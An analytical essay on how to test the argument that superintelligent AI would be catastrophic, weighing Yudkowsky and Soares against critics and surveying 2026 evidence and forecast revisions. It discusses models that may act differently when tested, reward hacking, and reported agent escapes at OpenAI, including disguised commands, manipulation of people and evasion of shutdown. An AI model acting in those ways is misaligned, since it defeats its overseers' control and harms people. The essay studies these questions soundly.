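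Barnett and colleagues also attack the analogy behind the premise. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which selected people for having children and produced people who like ice cream. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution could act only on genes, which contain nothing that a person learns in life, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think training is more like bringing up a child. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too. S.K. answers that societies have condemned extramarital sex just as firmly, with less success. Both examples are fair, and they suggest that the premise is a matter of degree, which researchers can measure by testing how often a trained model does what its developers wanted in situations they didn't foresee.

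Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because its strength as evidence depends on how likely an AI with dangerous goals is to behave well while it is still weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader sees a 50% chance that today's training produces goals that would be deadly in a superintelligence. If a model with such goals has a 90% chance of getting through a year without a serious incident, and a model without them has a 99% chance, an incident-free year lowers the reader's estimate from 50% to about 48%. If the dangerous model had only a 20% chance, the same year would lower the estimate to about 17%. Yudkowsky and Soares reason as if the dangerous model's chance were near 90%, and Barnett and colleagues as if it were much lower.

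If a dangerous model had a 90% chance of behaving well, Yudkowsky and Soares could treat good behaviour as weak evidence and bad behaviour as strong evidence without contradicting themselves. A serious incident would be ten times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, so it would raise the reader's estimate of the danger from 50% to 91%. But they couldn't dismiss good behaviour as no evidence, and weak evidence adds up. Ten generations of models without a serious incident would lower the estimate from 50% to 28%, provided that each generation counted independently. Millions of conversations with the same few models aren't independent in this way, because the same flaws in training would underlie all of them.

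Researchers can try to estimate how often a model with a harmful goal would behave well in tests. They can train such a goal into a model on purpose, then give the model to testers who don't know about it. S.K. argues that these experiments are limited because the best models can probably tell when somebody is testing them. A model that knows it couldn't survive without people also has little reason to act against them, so its restraint is weak evidence of what it would do if it could win.

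The cookies seem absurd as evidence of a plot because people know a lot about colleagues, and hardly any colleagues are poisoners. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligences. Yudkowsky and Soares try to fill the gap with a counting argument. They say that most of the goals that could make an AI act friendly would turn out badly if the AI pursued them hard. The essay *Counting arguments and AI* objects that this sort of reasoning would also seem to rule out a phone's autocorrect, which has far too many possible words to search through. Autocorrect works because it doesn't search them all, and training doesn't pick goals at random either. The number of possible bad goals therefore matters less than which goals training tends to produce, and finding that out takes experiments.

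### The gap between before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares say the central difficulty is the gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap but need them to work after it.

Barnett and colleagues question whether there is a sharp line between AI that people can switch off and AI that can take over the world. They give the example of Microsoft, which can't simply be switched off but can't take over the world either. They expect AI to spend a long time in the same position, able to resist control in some circumstances but not in others, while people notice problems and fix them. They say OpenAI made its models much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares had answered part of this objection with a fable about enslaved dragons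 that will kill their masters once grown, however long that takes. Barnett and colleagues object that there are no data to support the fable.

A more careful objection, raised in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that conditions before and after the gap differ but may be alike in the ways that matter. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. To show that safety methods won't carry over, one has to say what will be different and why it matters for those methods. S.K. does name one difference, that an AI may act differently once it knows it can escape, which is a better argument than the one about dragons.

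Barnett and colleagues predicted a long middle stage, and that prediction can count for or against them before any superintelligence exists. Its first serious test came in the summer of 2026.

### The book after one year

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, published on 16 September 2026, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien review events since the original book's publication. They begin with programming agents that can work alone for hours and Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking skill they compare to a nation state's. They then discuss the agents that escaped at OpenAI, dating the first escapes to May, the large waves of online activity to June and the attacks on other companies to July. They also mention a similar case at Anthropic in which agents manipulated people. They write that the agents debated, pressured one another, chose leaders and made sacrifices for the group.

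The escapes and attacks support the premise about goals, because the companies intended none of them. They also support the theory of instrumental convergence.

This evidence fits the other side's views about as well. Barnett and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the most plausible risks were those with precedents in existing systems. One of their two examples was reward hacking, or getting a high score by a method the developers didn't intend. The attack on Hugging Face was reward hacking on a large scale. Agents that argue, follow leaders and cheat in exams also seem much more human than alien.

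Yudkowsky and Soares listed escaping onto the internet, along with self-improvement and inventing new biotechnology, as things an AI can't do "before" it is able to kill everyone. In 2026 agents escaped while they were still nowhere near that point, so a middle stage of some length does exist, contrary to the book's sharper wording. In their Mechanize essay, Barnett and colleagues had also expected people to use that stage to correct mistakes, but OpenAI's staff saw warning signs and let the test go on. Barnett and colleagues treat it as settled that companies will reliably take such opportunities to learn, which is now an open question.

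Two days before the anniversary, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) published a rival interpretation of the incidents in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They say that people in AI safety treated the incidents largely as a crisis over AI's goals that will get worse as agents learn to reason covertly. They take a position between that view and the cybersecurity profession's. Narayanan had already expected models to be able to escape.

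An event that fits what every party already thought gives outsiders little evidence about which party is right. The expectation that agents will become more covert is more useful, because Barnett and colleagues expect repeated fixes to make each generation easier to control. For each new generation of models, someone could measure the number of serious incidents per million hours of agents' work and the share of those incidents that monitors missed. If both figures fell as ability rose, Yudkowsky and Soares should become less confident. A rise would count against Mechanize's view. Measuring the share missed would require an independent search of the records afterwards, because a company's own count would leave out incidents it never noticed.

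### What a failed prediction refutes

Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, reminds readers that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". He sets this beside Malthus's warnings about population and the Y2K computer bug, though he adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. (Y2K is an awkward example, since programmers spent years fixing the fault before the date arrived.)

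A record of failed predictions seldom refutes the theory behind them, for a reason the physicist Pierre Duhem explained in 1906. A theory yields predictions only when combined with other assumptions, so a failure shows only that the theory or at least one of those assumptions is false. In the nineteenth century, Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and proposed that there was an unknown planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another planet, which they named Vulcan. They never found it, because the error was in Newton's theory, which Einstein's later replaced.

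Forecasters can divide the blame for a failed prediction between a theory and a supporting assumption with the arithmetic they use for conditional forecasts. Suppose somebody gives the theory a 70% chance of being true and the assumption 60%, independently. If both are true, the prediction must succeed, and otherwise it has an even chance. If the prediction fails, the theory's probability falls to 48% and the assumption's to 31%, so the assumption, which was less likely to begin with, loses more.

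Yudkowsky's forecast about nanotechnology could come true only if somebody built the machines by 2010, and nobody did. That is a good reason to distrust his dates and some reason to distrust his confidence in general, but it is almost no evidence about what training does to an AI's goals.

Barnett and colleagues make the more relevant complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models, or that models as able as today's would be easy to make friendly, and then maintained that their theory had always allowed for both. They say that either the two men reinterpreted their old claims or the claims were always too vague to fail, and that the result is the same. But the two cases differ, because a claim that had to be reinterpreted must have ruled something out, which means it was testable and failed a test. To show that this happened, critics would need to quote an earlier passage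 in which the two men said that AI of this ability would be hard to make friendly, since failing to predict that it would be easy is a lesser fault than predicting the opposite.

Yudkowsky and Soares have since added the assumption that weak AIs behave well because they are weak, or because developers trained them to look friendly. It reconciles their theory with the evidence, much as an unknown planet can explain an unexpected orbit. Adding it was legitimate because researchers can test it through experiments with hidden goals. If they keep finding nothing, the assumption will start to resemble Vulcan, the planet that astronomers proposed to explain Mercury's orbit but never found.

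Dated forecasts of AI doom test when superintelligence will arrive, not whether it would be catastrophic. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. If nobody has built a superintelligence by 2036, he will have been wrong about the timeline, but the thesis of the book will be no weaker than it is now. The same limit applies to the test proposed by Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, who asked LessWrong readers to reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 feels basically like 2025. Valentine suspects that AGI will always seem imminent, and admits to not knowing how to define "basically like". After the summer of 2026, not many readers are likely to think the condition has been met.

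### An argument that no progress could shift

Some scepticism is equally hard to test against evidence. In a video clip from the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi says there is no basis for claiming that AI will probably become smarter than people by 2030. Häggström (2026) transcribes her remarks in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*. Setting aside accidents and misuse, she argues that scenarios in which AI surpasses people depend on machines that can build machines smarter than us. She says nobody can specify exactly which operations such a machine would have to carry out, because anyone who knew would already have built it. She concludes that the prospect is "purely speculative" and that there is no rational basis for concern.

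Häggström, who works at the same institute, replied on 7 November that the argument applies to every technology that doesn't exist yet, since nobody can give full instructions for building one. It would even rule out ordinary forecasts of economic growth, which economists expect to come mainly from new technology. He also notes that the conclusion is ambiguous. Hattiangadi may mean that the probability is negligible, or that people should ignore it whatever it is. Häggström thinks the argument fails on either reading.

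His main example is nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone looking for a source of power in the atom was talking "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In August 1939 Szilard and Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the possibility of atomic weapons, and by Hattiangadi's standard their letter had no rational basis either.

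The letter is the weaker part of the example because by 1939 physicists had split uranium and knew that this released more neutrons, so Hattiangadi could say that they already knew the main operations. Szilard in 1933 is a harder case for her. He was right to worry even though he had only the outline of a mechanism and did not know which element would make it work.

Hattiangadi's argument also assumes that people have to know how a machine will do something before they can build it. That used to be true of most machines, but nobody could have written out in advance the operations by which AI now plays Go or proves theorems. Those operations came out of training that developers set up. The book's premise that developers don't understand what they build therefore counts against this sceptical argument.

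The argument is right that new inventions are difficult to forecast. Häggström likes a remark by the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who draws the same lesson, that a Stone Age planner who could foresee the wheel would already know how to make one. This difficulty is a reason for wide margins of error, which Yudkowsky's failed date for nanotechnology lacked. The classic statement of the self-improvement argument is also weak on timing. In 1964 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than people at all intellectual work would design better machines still. jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, quotes his conclusion that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Even if that is right, Good's reasoning starts from a machine that already exists, so it can't be used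 to predict when one will be built.

Estimates of when AI will surpass people come from measured trends, and forecasts of those trends have a track record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies had been a little too optimistic. Such forecasts are not baseless, because people can score them and they have mostly underestimated progress, though this doesn't show that AI will surpass people by 2030.

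A short clip can't show everything Hattiangadi thinks, and Swoboda and colleagues found that sceptical arguments about AI circulate mostly in interviews and posts and get little rigorous treatment in academic journals. But her argument, as it stands, would apply as well on the day before an AI surpassed people as it did in 2020. AI could be doing nine tenths of AI research while nobody could yet specify the remaining steps. Partial progress therefore doesn't count against her argument, whereas the premises about goals in Yudkowsky and Soares's book can at least gain or lose support from year to year.

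Rutherford was more useful, although he was wrong. He called atomic power "moonshine" because bombarding atoms was a very inefficient way to get energy out of them, and naming that obstacle meant Szilard could look for a way round it.

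## Forecasters and commentators who changed their minds in 2026

In autumn 2026 several AI forecasters and commentators said publicly that their timelines had been too long. Croxton reported on 19 November that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. His headline quotes one expert as saying "I was seriously wrong" and includes a forecast that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

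Both statements are about timelines. Someone who thinks superhuman AI will be easy to control can move their forecast of its arrival three years earlier without becoming more afraid of it. People also use "timeline" for different events. Mowshowitz lists six: when an AI has particular abilities, when it affects the physical world, when AI does AI research without people, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, when AIs are visibly in charge, and when everyone is dead. A sceptic might expect the first within two years but think the last will never happen.

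### What METR measured at Anthropic

Many of the revisions followed a study that METR published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and went through internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

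METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case the true acceleration is smaller, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It guessed, with much less confidence, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

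A year of fast progress can have a less alarming cause than a feedback loop. According to *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's own technical reports had suggested that a single exceptional model, Mythos Preview, produced a one-time jump. Such a jump raises the average pace for that year but not for later years. In a feedback loop, better models help researchers build still better models, so the fast pace continues or increases. Another year of data would make it much easier to tell which explanation is right.

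METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also couldn't publish its reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. Outsiders who changed their minds on that point were therefore trusting METR's judgement without seeing the data, which may be reasonable.

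On the same day METR published a second document, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. The review also finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. So the people who had seen the unredacted evidence thought that research was speeding up a great deal but that the models involved were not yet very dangerous.

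Two weeks later, METR updated its measurements of publicly available models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

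METR had also added tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the resulting tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

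In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) called the November study the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She ranked it well above the attack on Hugging Face, which she had helped to investigate. She works at METR but took no part in the study and hadn't seen the unredacted version.

She argues that if AI doubles the overall pace, it must be speeding up the researchers by far more. A model's ability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and on how efficiently the developer uses that power. Better research improves only the efficiency, which therefore has to grow perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding those improvements takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple economic model gives

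speed of discovery = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With computing power fixed, doubling the speed takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so Cotra raises her estimate to about tenfold. She compares it to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated their own gain at about twelvefold.

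That agreement is weaker support than it looks. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI is far better now, but people's estimates of the time it saves them are no more reliable.

Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration in advance in its July 2026 safety policy. Progress had to be going, or look set to go, twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI had to be a plausible cause. Shortly before METR's study came out, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already had. Few of the sceptics' warning signs have a number and a baseline, as this threshold does, but Anthropic decides for itself when it has met the threshold.

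METR's figure was also the main reason why Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027.

### Sempere's reasons for doubt

METR's figures are about the speed of research, but doubts about catastrophe often have other grounds. In January 2023 Nuño Sempere explained in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* why he distrusted estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. Sempere, who belonged to the forecasting group Samotsvety, put the chance of doom at about 10% himself. That would have placed him on the border of the concerned group in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, so he was arguing against near-certainty.

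Events have weakened some of his reasons. He pointed out that the early arguments for AI doom came from people who pictured machines very different from today's, and he wasn't sure which of their fears still applied. His examples included self-improvement, alien values, a desire to dominate the world, and the ability to hide hostile plans until they could succeed. METR's study is evidence that AI is now helping to improve AI. The evidence for the others is much weaker. OpenAI's escaped agents did disguise some of their commands, but they were trying to pass a test.

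Sempere also doubted that anyone could forecast accurately across decades, and he expected surprises such as pandemics and wars mostly to delay AI. Both points matter less if the recent revisions are right, because the forecast then covers only a few years, which leaves little time for surprises to cause a delay.

Two of his expectations have held up well. He thought the dangers of extremely powerful AI might appear earlier in limited, less harmful forms, and the attack on Hugging Face was one example. He also thought AI might reach a level that would once have looked like magic without changing the world faster than people could adapt, as happened with electricity and the internet. AI now proves famous theorems, but total economic output and employment seem to have changed little.

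No event could settle Sempere's complaint about long chains of reasoning. An estimate built from several steps usually comes out lower than one a worried person gives directly. Some people in his circle took this as proof that the step-by-step method was biased. Sempere thought they should also consider that catastrophe might require several things to go wrong, and split their belief between the two explanations.

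Another of his main reasons was that the people who argue about AI risk are a self-selected group. A small, clever community had spent years developing arguments that AI is dangerous, and nobody had put as much effort into the other side. He quotes a fellow forecaster's comparison with Christian apologists, who can answer every common objection partly because few atheists make a career of arguing with them. A neuroscientist who thinks the risk is one in a million will return to neuroscience instead of joining the debate, so the debate can look one-sided even if the absent experts are right.

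This has become less true since 2023. Open Philanthropy paid prizes for counterarguments, and Narayanan and Kapoor have built a research programme around theirs. METR's study is also a measurement rather than an argument. But Sempere also worried about which evidence becomes public, and in the November study the company under investigation decided what outsiders could see.

He distrusted social pressure too. He had noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area often became more worried about AI, and thought that taking people away from their normal surroundings makes them easier to persuade of anything, true or false. This objection also applies to the November revisions, which came within two weeks of one report, from people who read one another's drafts. Cotra, for instance, thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project for their comments. Agreement among these five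 people is therefore much weaker evidence than five independent forecasts would be.

In 2023, Sempere put the chance of doom at 10%, and gave about a 40% chance that by 2070 it would be possible and affordable to build advanced AI that seeks power. If doom requires such AI, these numbers imply a 25% chance of doom once it can be built (10% ÷ 40%). Someone who held those views, and whom faster progress has since convinced that such AI is certain to be feasible by 2070, should therefore go from 10% to 25%. Going higher would take evidence about the steps between feasibility and doom.

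He didn't list any events that would change his mind. Near the end he admitted that he might well have put himself in a position where other people's arguments couldn't change it. Someone who discounts arguments because of who makes them can still be persuaded by measurements, but only if they say which measurements would count.

### Who brought a date forward, and who became more afraid

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz. In June 2025 Patel wrote that artificial general intelligence wasn't imminent, and gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does in any white-collar role. Superintelligence is a more demanding standard, so his view has shifted more than the two years between the dates suggest.

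His main reason in 2025 was that models didn't learn from experience as a new employee does, so the evidence to wait for was a model that gets steadily better at a job over months of doing it. METR instead measured how fast a company improves its models. The two can be reconciled if faster research is likely to solve the problem of learning on the job, but a reader of the 2025 essay couldn't have predicted that this evidence would come before his change of mind.

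Paul Christiano, by contrast, was worried about AI long before 2026. After the METR study he gave three days of talks and an interview to Patel. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thinks very rapid progress is close, that AIs could take over within six to twelve months, and that people should pause until they are much better at aligning and securing AI. In 2022 he gave transformative AI only a 25% chance of arriving by 2040.

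Christiano already believed in this danger and has brought its date forward. His forecast is about takeover rather than ability, so it is much more alarming than Patel's. But "could take over within a year" doesn't give his probability of a takeover or show whether that probability has changed. He may well have raised it, since a shorter wait leaves less time to make AI safe.

The same link explains why Cotra described a finding about speed as news about risk. The link holds only for people who think safety work needs more time than it would now get. A sceptic who thinks AI will stay a controllable tool has no reason to fear it more if it arrives in 2028. Gary Marcus raised his estimate of the chance of extinction, but he blamed the people in charge rather than the speed of progress.

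### Todd's scorecard

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, checked his own and other people's forecasts after 18 months. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and readers accused him of believing the companies' hype. In August 2025 he joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and made numerical forecasts.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
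|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes with 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
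| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel on both tests. He had predicted a task length of six hours by the end of the year, which looked about right in October.

The last row shows the largest miss. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each. AI produced a computer-checked proof for one of them in September 2026, and in November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt was one of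 the few who predicted it, and when he did so in July 2025, Marcus called the idea "pure fantasy".

Todd found two mistakes behind his low forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often guessed halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. He had also misjudged how scores rise. He thinks a model's rise from 2% to 4% in one period is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had been expecting something closer to 12%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his later forecasts were more accurate.

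He also suggests assuming that whatever company leaders promise in six months will take six to eighteen. They were the only group he found mostly too optimistic. By September 2026, even "AI 2027" had underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It predicted that the largest would be earning $38 billion a year, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Todd's scorecard gives only limited support to his headline, which says almost everyone underestimated AI. He was marking his own work and chose which forecasts to discuss. Three of the five rows measure what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers, so they are closer to one surprise than to three. Most forecasters, Todd included, also correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Sceptics who said in 2025 that AI would stall were wrong, but the evidence so far doesn't refute those who said its economic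 effects would take a long time to appear.

None of the questions was about whether AI would have harmful aims or whether people could control it. Forecasters' errors about what AI can do are a reason to distrust the dates they predict, but don't show that they have underestimated the danger.

### Sceptics who held their ground

The philosopher Dan Williams remains a sceptic but concedes a great deal to the other side. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) describes the view that AI will soon automate the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce systems far better than any person at virtually every mental task, and that those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. He accepts the direction of all three claims but disputes their speed and scale, expecting self-improvement to be slower, superintelligence to be less powerful and more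 uneven, and change to be more gradual.

Williams calls his position responsible AI scepticism and counts Steven Pinker and Arvind Narayanan among those who share it. Sceptics of this kind don't dismiss language models as fancy autocomplete or predict that the technology is about to hit a wall. Williams argues that people worried about AI have forecast its abilities better than many of their critics, citing METR's findings, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the 2.3% chance that superforecasters gave the Olympiad result. He doesn't give a probability of catastrophe from either before or after he changed his mind, so his essay is best read as a concession about where AI is heading.

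One of his reasons for doubt is that extraordinary things rarely happen. On the superintelligence view, the largest and fastest change in human history will happen within a few years, and anybody who had bet against every earlier prediction of that sort would have done very well. This is a good reason to start from a low probability, but new evidence can outweigh it. A reader who starts at 1% and then sees evidence that is twenty times as likely if the view is true as if it is false should move to about 17%. A sceptic can dispute the factor of twenty, but can't dismiss new evidence just because the starting probability was low.

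Williams says he knows of no decisive argument against the superintelligence view. He says sceptics must therefore accept that it may be true, and that societies should give this possibility heavy weight in their decisions. A person can support strong precautions on that basis without expecting a catastrophe.

Sayash Kapoor didn't change his mind either, and METR's November update gave him little reason to. He told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Developers have made AI much better at programming and mathematics by rewarding it for correct answers, which a computer can check. Newsroom America notes that this is harder when success is ill-defined or slow to appear, as when someone chooses a new direction for research. If most of the value comes from that choice, AI could write all of Anthropic's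 code and people would still set the pace. METR's failed test designs are slight evidence for this. The doubling of Anthropic's overall progress is evidence against it, although METR measured the doubling on well-specified tasks, where Kapoor would expect it.

O'Shei (2026) raises a different objection in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*. He argues that engineers who write code and fix errors several times faster still have to wait for time on computer clusters to test their ideas, and that the tests also need electricity and clean data. He adds that a doubled index shows AI tools are useful to the people who build them, which is a long way from AI improving itself without friction.

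Cotra's calculation already includes much of this, since limited computing power is why ten times the labour produces only twice the progress. But her formula assumes that more labour always helps somewhat, however scarce the machines are. If experiments become a strict limit, extra labour will add nothing. On Mowshowitz's reading of the study in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. O'Shei's objection is therefore a prediction about the next year or two, and it will have been wrong if Anthropic's models keep improving faster while the company's computing power grows at the old rate.

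Some of the best-known sceptical writing of the autumn came too early to be a response to METR. On 27 September the economics blogger Noah Smith published a guest post by Ramez Naam, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), which makes a sceptical case about AI that improves itself. Smith had debated the subject with Naam in private and persuaded him to write it up. He admires Naam for foreseeing the rise of solar power and batteries long before most people did. Publishing the post doesn't show how far Smith agrees with it, and his introduction does not amount to a change of mind about AI risk.

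In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, the journalist Natasha Lennard (2026) rejects the choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption, because accepting it means ignoring data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get incredibly rich. The strongest version of her argument is that public attention is limited and that the people warning of doom profit from directing it towards the future. A faster index at Anthropic wouldn't rebut this, and might even strengthen it, since the company recently sold its shares to the public. But AI can cause harm both now and in the future, and whether executives gain from their warnings doesn't determine whether the warnings are true.

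### Whether they should have moved sooner

Mowshowitz thinks the people who shortened their timelines moved in the right direction but should have made many of these changes months earlier. Many of the November revisions look to him like people "fixing their failure to update previously". OpenAI and Anthropic had already been describing how fast they were moving, and he asks what anybody expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to show.

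We can tell when he is right from the rule that expected changes of mind must average to zero. Suppose someone would put the chance of superintelligence by 2028 at 50% if METR confirms the companies' accounts, and at 10% if it doesn't. If they think confirmation is as likely as not, their estimate beforehand should be 30%, and a 20-point rise after confirmation is justified. If they are 90% sure that METR will confirm the accounts, they should already be at 46%, and because they expected the news, confirmation should raise their estimate by only four points.

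So the complaint depends on how far people should have believed the companies. People had good reason to be cautious, because Anthropic was about to sell shares and stood to benefit from seeming to be ahead. METR had no such interest and saw data that the public couldn't. Waiting for an independent check is sensible if people give some weight to the unconfirmed claims in the meantime.

The AI Futures Project can show that it was surprised, because its published model had implied that so large a speed-up by November was very unlikely. Mowshowitz's criticism of that group can only be that its model was wrong, which the group has accepted. People who never wrote down what they expected METR to find can't show whether the report surprised them or only made them feel free to say what they already suspected.

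## What the cases share, and how a sceptic can write a usable test

This is how each attempt to test the case for catastrophe stood in December 2026. The steps in dispute are the arrival of capable AI, the aims of the AI or its users, the damage it could do, and people's control over it:

| Case | Step in dispute | Evidence named | Did they say how far they would move? | Judge | Resolved? | Who moved |
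|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | All, mainly the later ones | 172 questions | Only for AGI by 2070 | The organisers | 38 questions | Experts somewhat, superforecasters hardly |
| 2023 study of sceptics and concerned participants | All | Events by 2030 | Yes | METR, various panels or nobody | Open, some in dispute | Both groups slightly |
| Etzioni's canaries | Arrival | Four abilities | No | Nobody | One clearly fallen | No sign of it |
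| Future Fund prizes | Arrival, loss of control | New arguments | Yes, with a price for each threshold | The fund and some superforecasters | No, the fund collapsed | Nobody had the chance |
| Open Philanthropy contest | Arrival, loss of control | New arguments | No | Anonymous staff | In 2023 | Unknown |
| End-of-the-world bets | All at once | Human survival | No | Nobody needed | Due by 2028 and 2030 | Nobody |
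| Olympiad bet | Arrival | A gold medal by 2025 | Christiano did | The two men | In 2025 | Christiano conceded, but his new estimates are unknown |
| Caplan's exams | Arrival | Top marks on five exams of six | No | Caplan, with an appeal | Due by 2029 | Caplan, about ability only |
| Marcus and Brundage | Arrival | Eight tasks of ten | No | A panel | Due at the end of 2027 | Nobody yet |
| "AI 2027" and "Normal Technology" | Arrival, control | Dated claims, strong AGI | No | The authors | Partly | One side, on dates |
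| Yudkowsky and Soares against Mechanize | Aims, control | Nothing agreed | No | Nobody | No | Nobody |
| METR's study of Anthropic | Arrival | Speed of research | Rarely | METR | In November 2026 | Several forecasters, on dates |

Most of the people who visibly changed their minds did so about when capable AI will arrive or how good it already is. Very few have published a new estimate of the danger. In the 2023 study, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20% over eight weeks, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates were responding to news rather than to their opponents' arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues report that these three lowered theirs because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

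Ability is easier to test than danger because companies want to show off what their models can do. A company that thinks its model can win a gold medal in a mathematics competition will try the problems, which mathematicians with no stake in the result have already written. No one would cause a disaster as a test, so evidence of danger comes mostly from accidents, and the company responsible usually holds the records. The two sides then argue about whether the accident was as bad as the one they had in mind.

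AI progress that meets a sceptic's test can also be ambiguous evidence of risk. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that engineers would have to solve limited versions of AI safety before driverless cars and AI doctors came into practical use. Someone could therefore find the arrival of these two technologies slightly reassuring, even though Etzioni counts them as warning signs.

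The end-of-the-world bets are an exception, since they concern danger and will still resolve on fixed dates without much argument, but only because they depend solely on whether anybody is alive. A more useful exception is the question of whether METR will find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown. An evaluator can investigate that on purpose, without waiting for an accident. Rosenberg and colleagues paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, and for 49 of the 121 pairs this was the question expected to narrow their disagreement most.

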